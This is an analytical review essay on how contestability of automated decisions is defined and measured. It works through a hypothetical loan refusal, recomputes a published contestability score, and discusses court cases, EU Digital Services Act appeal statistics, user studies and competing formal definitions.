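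Explainability has the largest weight because Moreira and colleagues think other properties depend on it. They fixed the order of importance and then chose one of many sets of weights that fit it. With these weights, replacing an opaque model with one that is explainable by design adds 0.15 to the score, while extending the right to contest from experts to end users adds only 0.06. Ana would probably gain more from the second change, since an explanation of the model would not oblige anyone to look at her payslip.

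### Recomputing the case studies

Moreira and colleagues also score a bank's loan system and a news recommender, and estimate how much each of the three systems could improve. Several printed totals do not match the points given for the eight properties.

| System | As described | With highly feasible changes | With moderately feasible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, printed | 0.551 | 0.622 | 0.927 |
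| Radiology, recomputed | 0.551 | 0.622 | 0.867 |
| Loans, printed | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Loans, recomputed | 0.513 | 0.801 | 0.960 |
| News, printed | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| News, recomputed | 0.376 | 0.540 | 0.872 |

For radiology, the discrepancy comes from openness to contestation. The improved version scores 1 out of 2, which should contribute 0.060, but the paper's total includes 0.120. Either patients can now contest results and the system should score 2, or the total should be 0.867.

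The paper also lists a formal appeal process among the highly feasible changes, yet openness stays at 1 in that scenario. If patients could use the process, the total score would be 0.682. In the most improved version, the largest gain (0.15) comes from full marks for explainability. Those marks would require a model that is explainable by design, but none of the paper's recommendations involves replacing the model.

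The loan system is much like the one that refused Ana. Its model is opaque, and it uses LIME to produce short reasons such as "high debt-to-income ratio". Applicants can appeal online for free, and a separate internal team reviews the appeals. But the process is only in English, often takes more than 30 days, and is mentioned only in the terms and conditions. The loan system scores lower than the radiology system on the recomputed figures, even though the radiology system gives patients no way to appeal.

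Two of the lender's marks are also doubtful. One is its 1 point for openness, because the questionnaire gives 2 when end users can contest decisions. With 2 points for openness, the lender's total would be 0.573.

The lender also gets full marks for safeguards that the paper calls "minimal". The paper's main text defines safeguards as protection against retaliation or harm when people contest a decision, and this lender offers no guarantee against retaliation. The questionnaire instead counts mechanisms that prevent harmful decisions, which is closer to the safeguards in *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022). Under the main text's definition, the lender would get no points for safeguards and its total would fall from 0.513 to 0.393. That drop is twice the difference in score between letting applicants appeal and letting only experts appeal.

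### What the score can be used for

The score is most useful for comparing two versions of the same system when the same people assess both. If a lender translated its appeal forms and published a timetable, its marks for ease of contestation would rise, and an auditor could check both changes. The questionnaire also gives auditors a reasonable list of things to ask for, including logs and appeal statistics.

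Comparing different organisations is riskier because each one assesses itself, and Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments are subjective. Users rate the quality of explanations, but the statements they respond to suit professionals better than applicants. For example, one is about understanding an explanation in the context of one's work.

A score also means little without a pass mark. Moreira and colleagues consider a low score appropriate for the news recommender because little is at stake. Their questionnaire records the severity of a system's effects and its degree of autonomy, but neither counts toward the total, so someone would still have to decide what score is good enough for a lender's system.

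### Minimum requirements and multiplied terms

One way to keep strengths elsewhere from hiding a missing appeal route is to multiply the terms. Each property's share of its maximum could be raised to the power of its weight, and the results multiplied:

CAS* = Π (sₚ / sₚᵐᵃˣ)^λₚ.

Multiplying the scores would make the total zero if any property scored zero. But this would barely affect the radiology system, whose score would fall only from 0.551 to 0.521, because letting clinicians contest still earns it half the points for openness. The lender would score zero because it has no points for adaptivity, even though its applicants can appeal. Multiplication would work only if patients' access were scored separately and the less essential properties were still added together.

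Setting minimum requirements would be simpler. An auditor could first check whether the people affected have a working way to challenge a decision, and calculate a score only if they do. Some of the 21 criteria listed by Moreira and colleagues could serve as minimum requirements. One is that a challenge must be able to change the outcome, but a system can fail this criterion and still score well.

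*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a test of this kind. An affected person must be able to see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. The radiology system fails this test, however good its logs are. Under *Beyond Explanation*, an appeal process that exists on paper would also fail if it had unrealistic standards or no remedies.

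Such tests still contain words that need defining, like "prompt" and "impartial". A regulator could set a 30-day deadline and bar the original decision maker from the review. It would be harder to write a rule for whether Ana's objection to the use of parental leave got a serious answer.

### Checklists used by governments and companies

General AI checklists tend to give contestability little space. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) contains 245 questions for assessing AI risks, arranged under Australia's eight AI ethics principles. Contestability has four questions, the fewest of any principle, compared with 57 for accountability. One of the four is whether an organisation has "planned or established" a process for clients who want to challenge a decision, so a lender with only a plan could answer yes before anyone was able to appeal.

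Lee and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality", and they want organisations to supply evidence with their answers. When they tried the questions on eight projects at an Australian research organisation, contestability scored as a relatively low risk. The projects were at an early stage, so the result is weak evidence about systems that already make decisions about people.

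The same paper includes a simple score for compliance with the EU's AI Act. It has 21 questions worth one point each, and only a system with all 21 points counts as fully compliant. Below 21, the organisation sets its own threshold for "partial compliance", and every missing point counts equally.

Some governments now require assessments before agencies use AI. In Australia, many federal bodies must assess the AI uses that a government policy covers, according to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*. The tool uses eight ethics principles, including contestability. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool* reports that 21 agencies volunteered to try an earlier draft in late 2024. Agencies should also notify people when AI has materially influenced an administrative action that significantly affects them, which matters because people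 can't contest a decision they don't know about.

Canada's questionnaire puts more emphasis on the stakes. The version in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) covers how long a decision's effects could last and whether they are reversible, and has a separate section on procedural fairness. Another question is whether the agency has checked for variables that could stand in for protected characteristics. If Ana's lender had to answer that question, it might have to examine its use of career breaks before she complained.

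*Two Models of Event Finality* (2026), a study from outside explainable AI, compares how two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, settle bets on real events. It measures contestability without combining everything into one score, recording separately whether the rules allow a challenge, how many disputes people raise, whether the final result differs from the first, and how long the process takes. A market with no recorded disputes does not count as uncontestable, because people may have had the chance to object and not needed to.

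An auditor could report the same four facts about Ana's lender. If applicants could appeal but the lender had never changed a decision, the report would show both facts, whereas a single score could hide that no decision had ever changed.

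## What happens when people contest automated decisions

A lender can publish an appeal form and score well on a questionnaire yet never change a decision. Studying real contestations helps identify which parts of a definition matter in practice. The best records come from courts and social media platforms, and some researchers have asked people what they would need to contest a decision.

### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

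In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart also analyses 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and lists five ways in which contestation can fail. In Ana's case they would look like this:

- Opacity: the lender refuses her without giving a reason.
- Explanation without evidence: the lender tells her that her income is too low, but she can't see the figure or test another one.
- Evidence without a forum: she has a payslip that proves the mistake, but nobody will look at it.
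- A forum without standards: an employee reads her appeal but has no criteria for deciding it.
- Standards without remedies: the lender admits the mistake and leaves the refusal in place.

Someone contesting a decision has to get past each obstacle to reach the next. Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the first obstacle, and uses the legal cases to study the second.

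The cases date from 2012 to 2025 and cover employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and the liability of online platforms. Stewart found them through legal databases, regulators' records, journalism and lists kept by advocacy groups. Stewart counted a case as a success if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the plaintiff, an injunction or a regulator's finding against the defendant. Full access to evidence meant having the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. Partial access meant having outputs or visible patterns but not the inputs or the logic.

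| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

People with at least some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and people without it won 1 of 11. In one successful case, a US regulator showed from the pattern of rejections that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had filtered out older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. In one failure, Eric Loomis could not examine how the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had weighed the facts about him, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in his sentencing. The only success without access came in California in 2021, when public outcry and pressure from legislators ended mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

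The gap is so large partly because lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and defendants often settle once damaging documents come out. A strong case may also be more likely to win both access and the final judgment. Stewart acknowledges all this and doesn't claim that access causes success.

The coding could widen the gap further. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Plaintiffs with specific claims probably had better cases anyway. Government agencies, which often have powers to demand documents, had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, and a finding by a regulator counts as a success. The same investigation can therefore count as both access and success if it ends in a finding.

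Stewart coded every case alone. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access for 47 and on outcome for 48. He was consistent, but another coder might have read the cases differently. The results could also change as the 48 ongoing cases are resolved. If every ongoing case without access succeeded and every one with access failed, the success rates would be 64% and 72%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on 11 resolved cases.

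All six failures with full access were cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence doesn't help if the law doesn't recognise the claim. Without these cases, all 45 challenges with full access succeeded, a 100% success rate rather than the 97% stated in the paper. The paper is also inconsistent about who lost despite having access. For example, its text counts a case about LinkedIn salaries among these losses, but its case database lists that case as having no access.

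The platform cases are weak support for the point about liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court relied on an anti-terrorism law rather than Section 230, and in *Gonzalez v. Google* it declined to consider Section 230. Lower courts had dismissed both complaints before the plaintiffs could demand internal evidence, so the plaintiffs probably didn't have full access. The general point is still sound, since Ana could have complete data on how career breaks affect applicants and still lose because no law prohibits the practice.

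Stewart also compared the effect of explanations with that of access to evidence. Among people who had access to evidence, the success rate was 94% whether they had a detailed explanation or none. Four cases had a detailed explanation but no access, and all four failed. This fits the argument that explanation isn't enough, but four cases can't establish it, and the totals in this comparison don't quite match those in the main table.

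### Complaints against social media platforms

Court cases are rare and expensive. Far more people contest decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets users complain to a platform when it removes their content, suspends their account or leaves up something they reported. If the complaint fails, they can take the dispute to an independent dispute-settlement body, usually for free, or to court. The figures below combine automated and human decisions, so they show how appeals work at scale but not how often people succeed against automated systems.

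According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them. The rate varies enormously between services. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post based on the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, gives these figures:

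| Service | Complaints decided | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Services that disclosed outcomes received 45.3 million complaints, of which 39.1% succeeded. Google Search received another 17.8 million but did not report how many succeeded.

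Very few people take their dispute to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes submitted to such bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Many of these decisions were made without checking whether the platform was right, so the percentage doesn't show how often platforms are wrong when an outsider checks.

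Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how default decisions raise the share of disputes that users win. The centre, an outside body that hears users' disputes with platforms, asks the platform for the disputed content and can decide in the user's favour by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it made 7,378 default decisions. It reviewed the content in only 2,907 cases, overturning the platform in 1,714 and agreeing with it in 1,193. Users won 88% of all decisions but 59% of those in which the centre reviewed the content.

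The problem is worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspensions, but the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150 of them. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. The platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile.

In Stewart's court cases, people without evidence nearly always lost, but at the Appeals Centre, people win when the platform fails to send the evidence it holds. Decisions by bodies like the Appeals Centre are not binding, although the DSA requires platforms to engage with these bodies in good faith.

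Some platforms act on successful challenges far more often than others. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute-settlement body in Berlin that asks platforms whether they carried out its decisions. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% against Meta. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, though the low figures for Meta do not make the system look successful.

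The Appeals Centre has had similar trouble. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Some people do get redress. A Czech photographer whose picture Facebook removed appealed to the centre in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture the following March. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average, which may be too long for someone who earns a living from their account.

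These disputes also show that people other than the subject of a decision can have a reason to contest it. In 39% of eligible disputes, the complainant wanted the platform to remove content it had left up. The Slovak group digiQ reported posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others, and the centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases it reviewed. Definitions that mention only the decision subject would leave digiQ out, because the decisions were about other people's posts.

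### Why a reversal rate measures neither error nor contestability

The 46% figure covers only decisions that people contested, so it does not measure how often TikTok's decisions are wrong overall. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate across all decisions in the first half of 2025, and both figures could be right.

Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong. People contest a wrong decision with probability a and a right one with probability b. Reviewers reverse a contested decision with probability q if it was wrong and f if it was right. The reversal rate is then

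R = [e·a·q + (1 − e)·b·f] / [e·a + (1 − e)·b].

The error rate e is only one of five quantities that determine R. Suppose two hypothetical platforms each make a million decisions and have perfect reviewers, so q = 1 and f = 0. On the first, people contest half of the wrong decisions and 0.5% of the right ones. On the second, they contest 5% of each.

| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
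| Wrong decisions | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions contested | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Right decisions contested | 4,960 | 45,000 |
| Reversal rate | 45% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 4,000 | 95,000 |

The platform with the higher reversal rate makes far fewer mistakes and leaves fewer of them uncorrected. R could also be misleading when reviewers are imperfect. It would be near zero if a platform rejected complaints without reading them, and near 100% if it granted them to save money.

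A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. A marketplace might remove a product because its safety certificate is missing, then restore it when the seller sends the certificate. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the certificate is overruling evidence, and the removal was correct given what the marketplace knew. Cases like this could explain part of SHEIN's 93.5%, though Maynard's figures don't show the reasons for reversals.

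The rate also depends on what counts as an appeal. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals about past reports, of which the company approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of them because it judged that the dispute fell outside the DSA. Some of these exclusions were surely justified, but an organisation that decides which complaints are valid has considerable control over its own success rate.

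An organisation can estimate its error rate only if it checks decisions that nobody contested. Michigan's unemployment agency did something like this when it reviewed more than 22,000 fraud accusations that its MiDAS system had generated without human involvement. It found that about 93% were wrong.

R is also limited as a measure of contestability because it leaves out how hard it was to complain, whether the person could put their case, and what happened afterwards. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission's preliminary view is that Meta's appeals process doesn't let users submit supporting evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. An appeal without evidence can still correct an obvious mistake, but it wouldn't help someone like Ana, whose case depends on a payslip.

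People who complain can also lose access to the complaint process. The DSA requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently make manifestly unfounded ones. Kieran Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube, which also had one of the lowest reversal rates. Many of those complaints may have been spam. But if YouTube wrongly classed some valid complaints as unfounded, the people who made them lost those complaints and, for a time, the ability to make more.

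### Explanations, appeals and human reviewers

Appeal statistics don't measure what people think of the process. Yurrita Semperena's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, includes an experiment, first published in 2023, in which 267 people judged the fairness of invented loan decisions. The scenarios varied in whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system, and whether the decision could be appealed. Explanations improved people's view of the information provided, and a chance to appeal improved their view of the procedure. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

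That last result is surprising, given how much weight Article 22 of the GDPR puts on human intervention. It doesn't prove that oversight has no effect, and in a later study for the same thesis, Yurrita Semperena found that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. People's views depended on who the decision maker was, what type of model it used and where the data came from.

The point at which a human steps in also matters. Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision that differed in who conducted the review, whether the person affected could take part and how long it took. They compared many such choices to estimate how much each feature mattered, and found that people preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result. A person might reasonably care much more about whether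 an employee reads their appeal than about whether one watched the system at work.

All these studies measure what people prefer or perceive, and an appeal process can seem fair without correcting anything. Participants who read that an applicant "can appeal" don't learn whether the lender has ever granted an appeal. The experiments are good evidence that people value a chance to respond, but they can't show that a given process offers a real chance.

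### What people accused by a system would need

Interviews show in more detail what people would do with an explanation. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, most of them in the Netherlands and Spain. The interview scenario came from Amsterdam, which had designed but not deployed a system to estimate whether a reported home was an illegal holiday rental.

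Each participant received a fictional letter from their own city. It warned them about an illegal rental, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet about the system that listed the features that had raised their risk, such as the street code (+3.87) and the anonymity of the report (+2.5).

All the participants wanted to know why the system had flagged them, including which rule they had supposedly broken and what evidence the city had. The list did not include this information. One participant asked for a justification, saying "just give me that reasoning. Don't give me these numbers."

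Participants would contest different things depending on what they had done. Someone who had rented without a licence would accept the warning if the city showed good evidence. Someone with a licence could send it in. A person who had never rented out the home was in the hardest position, because it is difficult to prove that something didn't happen. Some participants wanted to question the system itself, but only in this situation. Several thought it unfair that an innocent person should have to correct the city's mistake, and a few wanted compensation for the time.

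Participants' knowledge of AI also affected what they wanted to know and what they were willing to challenge. The researchers had recruited seven people with low AI literacy, seven with medium and seven with high. Those with little knowledge mostly didn't want details of the model, because they weren't sure how to use them in an objection. Some participants with technical backgrounds were curious about the system, but even they doubted that the details would help. Those who had worked on fairness in AI were the most willing to challenge how the city had developed the system.

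Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, whom they expected to handle unclear cases better and to be able to change the result. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city would know much more than they did. They saw their own case as an individual matter but thought a group could more feasibly challenge the system, because it could compare cases and spot repeated errors.

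The study is small, and Yurrita and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and posters at their own institution. No participant faced a real penalty, and people who own a home to rent out are likely to be better off than many who depend on public services. The team had previously argued for contestable systems. The interviews can show what kinds of help people want and why, but not how common each wish is.

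Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied people in a much weaker position who were seeking land ownership in rural India or affordable housing in US cities. Many faced serious obstacles to using their formal rights. Lawyers and staff of non-governmental organisations helped them follow up applications and contest refusals, often over a long period. Karusala and colleagues conclude that systems should take on more of this burden by preventing wrongful refusals and making them easier to contest. The study covered public services in general, not only automated decisions, but applicants who cannot get an answer from an office would probably also struggle to use a portal that offers 50 model queries.

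### What a definition would have to include

Suppose a system is contestable if people with good grounds for a challenge usually get redress. The evidence above suggests that this depends on five steps: the person must learn of the decision and its basis, obtain the evidence, bring a challenge, have someone judge it on its merits, and see the result carried out. The probability of redress is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of these probabilities is 80%, the probability of redress is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A system can therefore meet a definition that covers only one or two steps and still fail most people with good grounds for a challenge.

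Outside bodies usually decide for the user, so Meta's results at User Rights make its platforms look highly contestable if contestability requires only a favourable decision, but barely contestable if it also requires redress.

A definition also needs a rule for missing evidence. Ana can supply her payslip, but only the lender can show how its model treats career breaks. If she loses whenever the lender withholds that information, the lender has a reason to withhold it. The Appeals Centre's default decisions remove this incentive in principle, but they have little force when the loser can ignore them. If the lender failed to produce the evidence in time, a binding version could require it to approve the loan, or at least to decide again without the disputed feature.

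The phrase "able to challenge" also needs a realistic standard. Someone with legal training and spare time may be able to use a process that most applicants can't. A definition could specify that an ordinary member of the affected group must be able to bring a challenge, with the help actually available to them and without being penalised for trying. It should also let organisations bring challenges when the evidence is a pattern across many cases, as with digiQ's disputes or a complaint about every parent's career break.

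The findings give less support for requiring an explanation of the model. The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted the city's reasons and evidence, and few knew what they would do with feature weights. Ana would probably find a copy of her file and the lender's policy on parental leave more useful than a detailed account of how the model reached 0.66.

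## Why no formal definition has been agreed

A formal definition could in principle cover every step from learning of a decision to getting redress. No existing definition does, and researchers have not adopted any of them as a standard.

### Who defined it first

Moreira and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "no formal definition exists" and presented theirs as the first. But Henin and Le Métayer had already published their framework for contesting decisions by appeal to norms in 2021, and Henin's list of publications includes a 2020 workshop paper on the same subject. Moreira and colleagues cite neither. They do cite Aler Tubella and colleagues' compliance contract and Leofante and colleagues' list of the components a contestable system needs, each of which formalises at least part of the idea.

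Moreira and colleagues may well have been the first to define contestability as a property of whole systems and give it a score, and this narrower claim would be easier to defend. In their introduction, they also concede that several definitions exist across disciplines, and complain that none is widely accepted.

Freiesleben and colleagues discuss both earlier attempts and still find "clear formal definitions" absent. They object that Henin and Le Métayer's framework needs a complete logical statement of the lender's norms and a ranking of argument strengths, which are hard to supply in practice. They find Moreira and colleagues' definition too broad because it covers risk analysis and accountability as well as the reversal of decisions. These objections concern the quality and scope of existing definitions, none of which has been agreed on.

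### Five versions of Ana's case

The definitions disagree about quite ordinary cases. Consider five versions of Ana's:

- Wrong income: she earns 42,000, but her file says 24,000.
- Rejected norm: she really earns 24,000 and her estimate of 0.66 is accurate, but she objects to the lender counting parental leave.
- No appeal: the refusal is correct and she would have defaulted, but the lender hears no appeals from anyone.
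- Unprovable repayment: her file and estimate are accurate and she would have repaid, but nothing available today shows it.
- Harm to a group: the lender raises its threshold to 0.75, which rules out Ana's accurate estimate of 0.72. The change halves approvals among parents returning from leave and hardly affects anyone else.

Assume that, except in the no-appeal case, the lender shows applicants their files, gives explanations they can act on, and hears appeals, some of which succeed.

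| Case | By error (Freiesleben and colleagues) | By argument (Dignum and colleagues; Leofante and colleagues) | By system property (Moreira and colleagues) | By information (Huang and Grote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong income | Contestable: the lender's own model approves her once the figure is right | Contestable for Dignum and colleagues, who allow arguments from factual error; Leofante and colleagues set input errors aside | System passes: appeals exist and some succeed | Contestable: her file and payslip show a serious possibility of error |
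| Rejected norm | Not contestable: the refusal follows the lender's own standards | Contestable: she can argue from values or norms, though she may lose | System passes, whatever her grounds | Contestable if a law, policy or other accepted norm rules out counting the leave |
| No appeal | Not contestable: there is no error | Not contestable: no exchange can begin | System fails: nobody can take any action | Not contestable: no information points to an error |
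| Unprovable repayment | Normatively contestable, because she would repay, but not epistemically | She can object, but has no argument strong enough to win | System passes | Not contestable: she has nothing to show |
| Harm to a group | Not contestable: each refusal follows the threshold | Contestable: a challenge can target the whole model | System passes: an audit can count as a successful challenge | Not contestable: the complaint concerns the use of the model, not one decision |

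Only the wrong-income case comes close to a unanimous yes. When there is no appeal, the answer is no under all four approaches, but for different reasons. If the lender opened an appeals office, the answers by argument and by system property would change. The other two would stay the same, because the refusal would still be correct. Neither of those two approaches counts the lack of an appeal as a fault, although it would breach Article 22(3) of the GDPR if that article applied. In *Beyond Explanation*, by contrast, Stewart treats the lack of a forum as a failure in itself.

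Ana would have repaid the loan but cannot prove it, so the lender has wronged her and she can do nothing about it. Freiesleben and colleagues remark that showing such a decision to be epistemically incorrect would require Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows enough about the present to predict the future. Calling the refusal "contestable" therefore describes the lender's mistake but gives Ana nothing she can use to challenge it.

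Huang and Grote deliberately exclude the group complaint, although they accept that a model can unjustly harm a group without harming each of its members.

### Different purposes

These results suggest that researchers disagree because they want definitions for different purposes. Huang and Grote describe theirs as pragmatic and do not try to capture every use of the word. They want to work out what information to give an applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want to know which decisions a lender ought to reverse. Moreira and colleagues want to help organisations meet regulatory demands.

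A shared definition of contestability could be possible even though its purposes differ. Methods for recourse also have conflicting aims, but they fit one formula because it lets each user decide how to measure the effort a change requires and which changes to allow. A formula for contestability could similarly leave open the target of a challenge, who may bring it, the permitted grounds, the standard of proof and the redress.

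But the template would contain little besides its blanks. Recourse succeeds when the model's decision changes, but researchers have no equally accepted test of when a challenge should succeed. They could therefore agree on the template and still give different answers about Ana's parental leave.

### Different laws

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that technical researchers have neglected contestability partly because it involves legal questions that vary between jurisdictions. Other work reflects this variation. Huang and Grote let the law or practice of each field determine what counts as compelling evidence. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026) examines how common-law courts could adapt their existing doctrine to automated decisions by public bodies. A lawyer trained in another tradition would start from different doctrine.

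However, people disagree even when they work on the same laws. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts, all from European institutions, who still classified appeals, audits and court remedies quite differently. The formal definitions also depend less on jurisdiction than this explanation implies. Freiesleben and colleagues start from the lender's own standards and turn to the GDPR only after defining their terms.

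A definition can treat the law as an input. Stewart applied one set of categories for evidence and outcomes to cases from 19 countries, which suggests that some comparison across legal systems is possible. This required some arbitrary thresholds, such as a $50,000 minimum for counting a settlement as successful. Such a threshold is tolerable in a study, but a regulator would find it harder to defend to someone who had settled for $49,000.

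### Weak incentives

Freiesleben and colleagues also observe that decision makers often have little incentive to give people evidence against their decisions. Recourse threatens a lender less because it assumes the refusal was correct.

Stewart argues that organisations also benefit from challenges, which can reveal defects that would otherwise go unnoticed, improve decisions and reduce liability. This is plausible when Ana challenges her income figure, because the lender gains a customer who will probably repay, and correcting one figure costs almost nothing. It is less convincing when she challenges the counting of her parental leave, because if she showed that this was unlawful, other parents could bring claims too. The lender's incentive to accept a challenge therefore depends on the grounds, and is strongest when its interests match the applicant's.

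Even where incentives are weak, that explains the shortage of appeals better than the lack of an agreed definition. Researchers wrote the formal definitions without needing lenders' approval. Lenders might have an indirect influence, since they hold the records of real challenges and researchers have mostly had to test their definitions on invented ones. A vague term may also suit a lender that wants to call its system contestable without changing it. But showing that this has kept the term vague would require evidence of lobbying or drafting by lenders, and none of the researchers who mention incentives provides any.

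### Separate research fields

Freiesleben and colleagues also conjecture, without offering evidence, that technical researchers may be uncomfortable with legal concepts. Some are clearly comfortable with them. Aler Tubella and colleagues turned a competition authority's findings into rules that a program can check, and Dignum and colleagues build on formal logics of obligation and permission, which other researchers had applied to legal argument in 2014.

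A better explanation may be that the relevant work is scattered across fields. An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, contrasts guidance on the GDPR, which suggests an internal review after the decision, with research on human-computer interaction, which treats contesting as a more interactive process that lets people shape the decision. Because both communities use the same word, they can disagree about its meaning without noticing.

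Formal papers on contestability also cite different earlier work. Moreira and colleagues cite Leofante and colleagues but not Henin and Le Métayer, while Freiesleben and colleagues do the reverse. Researchers may have read work they don't cite, and papers have length limits. Still, they will struggle to agree on a definition if each group compares its own with a different set of alternatives.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the more fundamental reason contestability has been neglected is that it lacks a clear definition. The neglect probably also helps explain the missing definition, because fewer people try to define a neglected subject. The history of recourse gives their view some support. Ustun and colleagues published a compact formula in 2018, and by 2020 Karimi and colleagues could review more than fifty technical papers. The formula may not have caused that growth, but it gave researchers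 a common problem to solve.

### Can the list of grounds ever be complete?

The explanations so far leave open the possibility that researchers will eventually agree. A more radical argument is that a complete formal definition is impossible:

1. A complete definition must specify the grounds on which people may contest a decision.
2. Someone can always object that the list of grounds leaves out one that it should include.
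3. That objection is itself a reason to contest decisions made under the list, but it is not on the list.
4. Therefore, no list is complete.

Dignum and colleagues accept that people could contest an institution's list of permitted arguments, but they do not draw this conclusion. Huang and Grote do not claim that their own list of common grounds is exhaustive, because nobody could imagine every situation in which a decision should be revoked.

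The third step fails if the list includes a ground for objecting to the list itself. Let Lₜ be the list at time t, and let g be the ground "this list should be different". If Lₜ contains g, Ana can argue that "the lender counted my parental leave" belongs on the list. If she wins, the next list, Lₜ₊₁, includes that ground; otherwise the list stays the same. This involves no paradox, because a challenge to the current list can only change the next one.

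If people can challenge g like any other entry, the lender might successfully argue for removing it, and nobody could then challenge the list. If the rules protect g from removal, the list contains one entry that nobody can contest. Either choice gives a coherent definition, but neither makes everything permanently open to challenge. Legislators face a similar choice when they decide whether a constitution's amendment rules can themselves be amended.

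Three practical questions would remain:

- Someone has to decide whether Ana's proposed ground belongs on the list, and by what standard. People could dispute that standard as well, so the process has to end with a court, legislature or other body whose decision is final.
- The rules must specify whether a new ground applies to old decisions. If it applies only to future ones, Ana could improve the list without getting her loan.
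- She must be able to express her objection. Dignum and colleagues' arguments use a formal language with a set vocabulary that both sides have accepted. If the vocabulary has no term for parental leave, she can't even state the ground she wants to add. A person would have to read her complaint in ordinary language and extend the vocabulary.

The impossibility argument also relies on too strict a standard for a definition. Logicians can define a valid proof without listing every theorem, and a definition of contestability could likewise specify how people raise and decide objections without predicting which ones will succeed. No formal definition can settle in advance every ground on which an objection ought to succeed. That is a serious limitation for a purpose like that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who want to identify the decisions a lender should reverse, but it matters much less for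 a definition of a fair procedure.

### Is contestability an essentially contested concept?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some disputes over the meaning of a word never end, even though neither side is confused. His examples of "essentially contested concepts" include art, democracy and social justice. Two people might agree on all the facts about a country and still disagree, with respectable reasons on both sides, about whether it is democratic, because one gives more weight to elections and the other to equal participation.

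Contestability meets some of Gallie's conditions fairly well. Gallie requires a concept to be complex, with parts that people can rank differently. Moreira and colleagues rank the parts of contestability by weighting them, and someone who cared more about appeals than explanations would choose different weights. Gallie also requires the concept to be open to revision as circumstances change, which seems likely for a term that people apply to new technology.

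Another condition is that the word expresses approval of something valuable. Australia's ethics principles use it this way when they say organisations should make their systems contestable, but Freiesleben and colleagues use "contestable" to describe a wrong decision, which a lender should want to avoid as far as possible. The two uses are therefore hardly competing definitions of the same achievement.

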